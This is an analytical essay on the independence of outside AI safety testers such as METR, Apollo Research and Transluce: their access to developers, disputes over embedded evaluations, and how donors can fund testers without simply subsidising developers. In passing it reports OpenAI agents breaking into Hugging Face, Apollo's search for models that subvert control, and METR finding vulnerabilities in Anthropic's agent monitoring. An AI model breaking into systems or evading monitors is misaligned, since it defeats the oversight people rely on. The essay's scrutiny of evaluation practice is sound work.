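METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A reader who commented on the summary thought METR had dropped such claims to protect its relationships, and concluded that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. That goes a little further than METR wrote, since careful researchers leave out weak and marginal claims about anyone. But METR does mention the practice in a passage about working relationships. It would help to know whether METR dropped weak claims that flattered the companies just as readily.

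METR stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations", but asks for clearer disclosure standards in future. Its position is plausible, because a broad conclusion about four companies shouldn't depend on any one embarrassing detail. A tester that had knowingly distorted its conclusions would also have had little reason to publish a list of its concessions. Still, METR is judging its own bias, and the companies removed some of the evidence a sceptic would need to check that judgement.

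### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated from inside OpenAI. METR took no payment. It lists the result as a study of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which nobody could have done from outside. Hugging Face could examine what had reached its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other.

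The access was brief. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the model under different conditions to test an explanation. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for these limits during an emergency, but the limits still made the findings less certain.

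The investigators also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Limited access can therefore weaken a tester's report even if the tester is unbiased, and a tester that wants more time has to ask the company it is investigating.

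The tester also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report, ostensibly for some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't claim to know if the firings were justified, but he points out that they could discourage other staff from speaking to outsiders. A developer could reduce a tester's access in this way without changing their agreement.

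The investigation covered one incident that Hugging Face had already made public. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may successfully dispute these allegations. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, while METR needed an invitation to investigate even a public incident.

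### Evaluators inside the company

Many people in the field now want developers to host *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research, which also objects that ordinary tests come too late, argued in September 2026 that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a tester who only sends questions to a finished model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents.

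METR had tried a small version in March 2026, at the suggestion of someone at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and say it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

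Neither promise settled the terms. Charnock and colleagues propose a demanding set:

- Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.
- They work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
- The developer can redact sensitive information but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.
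- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer publishes a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts.

These terms would make testers less dependent on developers by settling in advance many things a developer now decides case by case, possibly after learning what the tester has found. The paper's summary also recommends agreed terms on evaluators' independence, but it doesn't specify who should pay evaluators or rule out a developer ending the arrangement.

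Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September and summarises them as a framework centred on specific claims and public reporting. Testing a specific claim makes a failure harder to hide, because the tester has to say whether it confirmed the claim, rejected it or couldn't tell.

The arrangements that developers have actually agreed to are less generous:

| Arrangement | Payment to the tester | Who decides what the tester sees | Who controls publication |
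|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | None | Each company, which could leave silently | METR, but companies approved any non-public information |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, October 2026 | None | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which rules on each further request | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
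| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Probably a fee | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |

Apollo Research normally asks clients to pay, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes OpenAI as having hired it. That makes a fee likely, but the article doesn't mention one.

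As Gyges argued, Anthropic can take away METR's place inside the company. OpenAI's pilots have fixed lengths, so it can end a tester's access by not renewing them. OpenAI and Transluce hope to run a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it is still negotiating access for the second.

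Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because it gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce employees who take part. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all reasonable grounds. But a company that vets individuals could also use such grounds as a pretext to exclude someone known for harsh reports, and readers wouldn't know unless Transluce told them.

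### Apollo Research's pilot and the dispute over its scope

Apollo Research announced its pilot on 16 November. Six of its staff were to work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them. They would examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

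UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research's access includes relevant code and data, training records with the models' available reasoning, and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo Research may talk to, though Apollo Research can suggest names.

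Apollo Research will publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes a further restriction, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning, for instance, Apollo Research would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before telling the public. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. It calls the rights to describe the conditions and limits of its own work "meta-transparency" rights.

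The disagreement began within three weeks of the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had committed to. According to Infobae, he said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the entire evaluation as part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their creators' goals. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

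Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo Research could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

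Whoever is right, the argument shows that testers who depend on a company don't always stay quiet. Meinke criticised a company that his employer needed for the next several months of work, and that was probably also paying it. But he was asking for more access, which is in a tester's own interest. It might be harder to publish a damaging finding about a model with no prospect of getting anything in return.

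Chen's reply also suggests how the pressure feels to a tester. OpenAI's research head said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He was treating access, which Apollo Research thought the public was entitled to know about, as a negotiation in which it was rude to complain publicly. The other three testers with OpenAI pilots either declined to comment to TechCrunch or didn't respond. Outsiders can't tell whether they were satisfied, bound by confidentiality, or unwilling to annoy OpenAI.

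### More evidence for the tester, less for the reader

Deeper access doesn't always give the public more to read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

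Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, worsening the risk that METR was worried about. This reason is serious and probably sincere, but it still leaves readers relying almost entirely on METR's judgement when METR itself relied heavily on Anthropic's goodwill.

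METR's report was awkward for Anthropic. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which a tester whose first priority was to please Anthropic would have left out.

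These findings were still easier for Anthropic to accept than some others would have been. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and evidence that AI is accelerating supports Amodei's argument that the industry should coordinate on its pace. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety promise or misled its board would be a harder test of METR's independence.

A rough calculation can help show whether embedding a tester is worth the extra dependence. Suppose an outside tester would find 20% of a developer's serious problems and report them all, while an embedded tester would find 60%. The public would learn less from the embedded tester only if it suppressed more than two-thirds of what it found. By METR's account, the details and comparisons missing from the Frontier Risk Report fall far short of that level. The developer can also fix problems that are never made public,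 so even an embedded tester that was timid about publishing its findings could make a model safer.

Readers may trust the embedded tester too much. If it finds 60% of problems but reports only 40%, the public is better informed than before, but anyone who takes "no serious problems reported" to mean that a well-placed observer saw none will be overconfident. A statement of what the tester asked for and didn't get, like the one Transluce has promised, would help readers correct for this.

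A tester would be best protected from this bias if a developer couldn't withdraw its access over a single report. Laws can help, but a law that requires developers to arrange audits, as Illinois's will from 2028, doesn't require them to readmit a particular tester. Longer agreements with fixed access rights would help more, especially if the developer could end them only for stated reasons and the tester could publish those reasons.

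Having several testers inside the same company could also help, because one might report what another leaves out. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has given its four testers different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. A developer could then give the most time and access to the tester it finds most agreeable. Testers could make this harder by refusing to work below the minimum conditions their own forum has set. OpenAI could easily do without one tester that insisted on publishing every refusal, but it would struggle to keep Altman's promise if all of them insisted on it.

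## When should a donor fund a tester that has paying clients?

If a tester already has paying clients, a donation may reduce what those clients pay instead of funding more testing. Donors therefore care about *additionality*, the work that would not have happened without their grant. Donors to Epoch AI, FAR.AI or Apollo Research can't ignore this problem, but METR's donors mostly can, because METR has no fees from developers that a grant could replace.

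### What $1 million can add

A hypothetical tester spends $4 million a year. Two developers each pay it $1 million for private tests of unreleased models, and donors give it the other $2 million. A foundation now offers another $1 million.

The tester could spend the grant on public research that no client would buy, such as a free test that any government can run on any model. Its budget would then rise to $5 million, and the public would get $1 million of research it would not otherwise have had.

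The tester could also use the grant to test one developer's model for free. That developer keeps the $1 million it would have paid, the tester's budget stays at $4 million, and the tester does the same work as before. In practice the loss may be smaller and harder to see. If the tester gives the developer a 30% discount because the grant has eased its finances, $300,000 of the grant has gone to the developer.

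Or suppose one developer demands a veto over publication, and the tester can't afford to refuse. With the grant, it can turn that client down and have the same staff test publicly available models and publish the results. The budget is still $4 million, but $1 million of private testing has become $1 million of public testing. The donor should subtract the value of the lost private test, which might have led the developer to fix a fault. If the donor thinks private testing is worth 40% as much as public testing, the net gain is equivalent to $600,000 of public testing.

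| Use of the grant | Tester's budget | Share from fees | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | $4 million | 50% | |
| Public research no client would buy | $5 million | 40% | $1 million of public research |
| Free testing for a developer that would have paid | $4 million | 25% | No extra work |
| Refusing a client that demands a veto | $4 million | 25% | $1 million of public testing, minus $1 million of private testing |

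A donor who looked only at the share of a tester's income that comes from fees would rate testing a developer for free as highly as refusing the client. Free testing has some value, because readers may trust a clean report more if the developer didn't pay for it. But the developer could earn the same trust by paying its $1 million into an independent fund, so a donor should ask the developer to do that first.

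A tester may not have to spend a grant that lets it refuse a client. Once the developer knows that the tester can walk away, it may drop its demand for a veto. The tester then keeps both the fee and the grant, and can publish what it finds. But the protection doesn't last long. Refusing a client that would have stayed for four years costs the tester $4 million, and a single grant covers only a quarter of that.

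Even a $1 million grant for public research can add less than $1 million of research. If the tester had already planned to spend $600,000 of its other donations on the same research, the grant frees that money for something else and adds only $400,000 of research. If the tester had no such plan, but there was a 70% chance that another foundation would have given the $1 million, the expected addition is $300,000, plus whatever that foundation does with the money it saved.

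### How funders choose

The *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, called for better capability evaluations and closed in April 2025. It required each new test to measure an AI agent's ability to do something directly relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research or undermining human oversight. High scores had to correspond to real ability. The tasks had to be hard enough to challenge world-class experts, ideally taking them days, so that a strong result would be compelling evidence of danger.

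These criteria concern the quality of the test, not the tester's other income. But they favour work that is unlikely to be funded otherwise, because a public test benefits every developer and government, and each would rather have someone else pay for it. The British and American institutes had used two tests funded through Open Philanthropy's earlier call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. However, public tests can soon become less useful. By the time of the 2025 call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

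The call also invited research into *verifiable auditing*, which would let a developer prove claims about a model, or run an outsider's test on it, without handing the model over. Verifiable auditing would need significant breakthroughs. A developer has little reason to pay for such research while it can ask the public to trust it, so a donor's money is unlikely to replace a fee that a developer would have paid.

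The Survival and Flourishing Fund compares organisations more directly. It gives several *recommenders* a budget to allocate, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay flat as the applicant gets more money, but can't rise. Someone who works on the fund's software explained this in a reply to the forum post *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*.

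Suppose a recommender has $500,000 to divide between two testers. The recommender values the first $300,000 for tester A at 10 points per dollar and anything more at 3, and the first $200,000 for tester B at 8 points per dollar and anything more at 2. The software gives A $300,000 and B $200,000. If B then wins a contract that would cover its most valuable project, the recommender can value every dollar for B at 2 points, and the software will give all the money to A. The method can therefore account for client fees, but only if the recommender knows about them and has thought about what they would pay for.

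Recommenders have little time for such investigations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he relied heavily on rules of thumb as a recommender in 2024 and 2025, even though he spent well over the required hours. For each organisation he liked, he published how confident he was that it was a good choice and how much more money he thought it could use.

His ratings also show that a tester's need for money can change quickly, so a donor who relies on last year's ratings could easily fund the wrong tester. In the 2024 edition of *The Big Nonprofits Post*, he rated METR's need as "None Whatsoever" because it had just raised a large sum. A year later he rated it "High", meaning that METR could probably make good use of more than $2 million. Over the same period, his rating for Apollo Research fell from "High" to "Medium", and Apollo has since become a company with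 investors.

### Does METR need more donors?

A commenter on Barnes's fundraising post praised METR's work but tentatively advised individual effective altruists to give elsewhere. The commenter saw METR's award from the Audacious Project as a sign that it could attract donors from outside the movement, whose money would otherwise go to causes the commenter thought less useful. The commenter also pointed out that many foundations can give only or mainly to ordinary American charities. Individuals can also fund groups with a different tax status, which the commenter thought were more likely to be short of money.

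METR's later fundraising supports this advice, because a $10,000 gift would be roughly 1/7,000 of the $71 million it secured. Small gifts might still help METR show that it doesn't depend on a few foundations, but it would need a great many such gifts.

Zach's *Quick take on longtermist donations for giving tuesday* used the same kind of reasoning to reach a more favourable view. It listed METR among the charities that could use more money and couldn't take any from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is the largest funder in the field and provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. If it would otherwise fill a charity's budget, another donor's gift mostly saves Good Ventures money. A gift to METR doesn't have this problem. Even so, Zach preferred to support the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York politician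 who backs AI safety laws.

Some testers accept money from Good Ventures but limit its share. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can "unlock" about a dollar from Good Ventures. A donor who gives such a tester $100,000 might increase its budget by $200,000. But if Good Ventures would have spent the extra $100,000 on another good project, it isn't new money for AI safety, and its added benefit is only the difference between what the tester and the other project would achieve with it.

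Grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. Staff at Coefficient Giving write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work in 2026. They have moved towards recruiting people to fill gaps for which they hadn't received good applications, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Mowshowitz advises donors to use their local knowledge, because the well-known opportunities are probably getting funded already. A donor who knows a capable two-person team with no clients or reputation could achieve more by giving $50,000 to that team than to a famous tester.

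### The trouble with funding only what would otherwise stop

A donor can take additionality too far. Mowshowitz criticises people who insist on being the "funder of last resort", giving only when a project would otherwise be in trouble. This gives organisations a reason to put their best work at risk, and those that save money or protect their core activities get less.

For example, two testers might each earn $500,000 in profit from clients. One spends it on public research. The other spends it on a larger sales team and tells donors that its public research will end without a grant. A donor who considers only how much research the next dollar would add will fund the second tester, and the first will learn to do the same next year. A donor could avoid this by promising in advance to pay, say, half the cost of any good public research, whatever the tester earns from clients. Some of that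 money would replace profits that testers would have spent on research anyway, but testers would no longer gain by neglecting their research.

Mowshowitz also recommends some *retrospective funding*, which rewards people for good work they have already done. This could be especially useful for testers with paying clients. In the earlier invented example, a tester with half its income from one developer expected to lose $3 million if it published a harsh report and $1 million if it published a lenient one. If donors had credibly promised to replace 80% of any income it lost for publishing a harsh report, that report would have cost it only $600,000, less than the lenient one.

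Such a promise would be expensive. The developer in that example was worth $10 million to the tester over four years, so donors would owe $8 million if it left. With a 30% chance of that, the expected cost is $2.4 million, although the developer might be less likely to leave if leaving no longer hurt the tester. Donors would also need a way to tell whether a client had left because of a harsh report or because of poor work. But if the promise worked, the tester could afford to lose the client, and no client would pay for that.

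### Should developers pay instead?

Mowshowitz writes in both editions that AI companies would fully fund METR in an ideal world. METR disagrees, at least if the companies would pay it directly. These positions are easier to reconcile if the companies pay through a levy or a regulator's fund and someone else chooses the tester. Until then, donors to METR are paying to keep it independent as well as to get the tests done.

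Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, makes a different case for philanthropy in an interview in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He says donors can pay for public goods before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators could later hire the experts those donors had supported. He also says AI safety infrastructure like Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

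Berger is defending his own organisation's grants, but he is probably right about a research group that needed donations to get started. His argument is weaker for an established tester with several clients. Even if the tester couldn't have started without donations, another grant may not add much.

### Grants or investments?

A donation to a for-profit tester can also make its shareholders richer. If a grant pays for a monitoring tool that the company later sells, the shareholders get some of the benefit of a tool they didn't pay for. A funder can reduce this problem with a *restricted grant*, which the company may spend only on a named project, such as a public test.

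Funders have different rules about such grants. In a separate call on AI governance, Open Philanthropy said it was open to restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies, but expected them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* doesn't let a company lead a project, but lets one take part alongside nonprofit researchers. A university could then own and publish the results, although the company might still learn something it could sell.

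A donor can also buy shares in the tester and give away any profit. Suppose a donor invests $1 million and expects to get $600,000 back on average, for a net cost of $400,000. If there is a 70% chance that nobody else would have invested that money, the tester gets an extra $700,000 on average, which is a good deal. If venture capital firms are competing to invest and the chance is only 10%, the tester gets an extra $100,000 on average, and the donor would do better to make a grant.

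A donor who invests in a tester may be able to demand conditions that the tester wouldn't accept from a small donor, such as a rule against selling itself to an AI developer. These conditions could do more good than the money. But an investor also profits when the tester sells more, including to the companies it assesses, so a donor who invests is less likely than an ordinary donor to encourage the tester to drop a large client.

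A donor doesn't have to make the same choice for every tester. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund invested in Apollo Research, and METR lists him among its supporters.

### When the donor has ties to a developer

A donor whose grant replaces a developer's fee can still have a financial interest in what the tester finds. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement, which also named Moskovitz as an investor. Both were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so their grants are unlikely to be meant to protect that investment. But a donor who owns part of Anthropic would still gain financially if a tester they fund wrote a reassuring report on its models.

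Mowshowitz says Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that people he talked to would stop trying to raise money from him. The arrangement also makes it harder for him to punish a tester for a report about Anthropic. The fund's recommenders disclose their conflicts of interest and vote on whether a colleague should be recused. These rules address the recommenders' conflicts, but much of the money still comes from Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic.

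Coefficient Giving has closer personal links to Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He also led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer reported the accusation and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

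Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said it doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that many of its interests overlap with those of the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving may also have had other reasons to turn down PauseAI US, such as disagreeing with its strategy. So Elmore's accusation isn't good evidence of bias, but Berger's denial doesn't rule it out.

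Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to update a list of relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year, including relatives, close friends and former employers. The legal team can then require disclosure to the people approving a grant, an independent review, or recusal. Coefficient Giving bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

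The policy is relevant to testers as well as developers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, as a former research scientist at Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving has funded Apollo Research, and the policy would require Mendel to disclose his former job if his work might involve a grant to it. Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, also commented on drafts of the 2025 call for evaluation proposals, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. Funders need advice from people who understand testing, but those people may prefer criteria that suit their own work.

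The public summary of the policy covers team members but doesn't mention the main donors' own investments. This gap is significant because, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Tuna and Moskovitz work with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Coefficient Giving could narrow the gap by stating with each grant to a tester whether its main donors own shares in a developer the tester assesses.

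### Money from developers' staff

Much more money with such ties may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated those gifts at about $38 billion, based on the company's value in February 2026. If a scandal cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the gifts would shrink by nearly $4 billion. Bad news about Anthropic would therefore hurt a tester that relied on them, even if no donor tried to influence it.

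The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. That overstates the current situation, since Moskovitz and Tuna's money comes mainly from Facebook, but it could become true if Anthropic's staff eventually provide most of the field's donations.

Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to be financially independent of it. But Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier developers.

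Even METR's ban on such gifts may not cover an employee's donation to a pooled fund, because the employee doesn't decide which charities get the money. METR accepts grants from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. Pooling makes it harder for an employee to influence METR, but if Anthropic's staff provided most of a fund's money, the fund's managers might worry about upsetting them. METR could deal with this by asking each fund what share of its money comes from developers' employees and publishing the answer.

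METR already seems to worry about such appearances. A commenter on Zach's post who appears to work at METR said that METR avoids Good Ventures' money to look neutral. The commenter, who didn't work on METR's strategy, mentioned Karnofsky's marriage and Open Philanthropy's political advocacy as likely concerns. If the reason were a donor's shares in Anthropic, METR would have similar grounds to refuse Tallinn's money, yet it accepts donations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. METR may think that the fund's recommenders provide enough separation, or that Karnofsky's family connection is more awkward.

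### What to ask a tester

Before giving money to a tester with paying clients, a donor can ask four questions.

1. **What share of your income comes from your largest client?** The answer should include subscriptions and any other sales, with free model use listed separately. A tester may have promised to keep its contracts secret, but it can usually give a range without naming the client, such as 20% to 30%. The donor should also ask when the contract ends, because a tester negotiating a renewal has more reason to be lenient.

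2. **Who decides whether your report appears?** A tester might say that it has "editorial independence" when its contract lets the client remove anything confidential. The donor should ask to read the clause itself. It matters most whether the tester can disclose that a client blocked a report or removed an important finding.

3. **What bad news have you published about a client that was paying you?** The tester should also say how many paid assessments it has done. If one in five assessments ought to turn up something serious, an honest tester has a 64% chance of finding nothing in two assessments, but only about a 1% chance of finding nothing in 20. A tester with 20 paid assessments and no published criticism should be able to explain why, perhaps because its clients allowed it to publish only three.

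4. **What will you do if we don't give you the money?** The donor can ask for two budgets, one with the grant and one without, each showing what clients will pay. If both contain the same public research, the grant probably won't add much of it. If expected fees are lower in the budget with the grant, some of the money is going to the developers.

Small donors may struggle to get answers. METR keeps some information about its funding confidential. A Longview grantmaker, replying to a complaint about secrecy in the review of AI safety funders, offered more information to people seriously considering gifts of over $100,000 or advising such donors. A tester could help everyone else by publishing its answers once a year, and a large donor could make that a condition of its grant. After a year, the large donor could also compare the tester's accounts with the two budgets.
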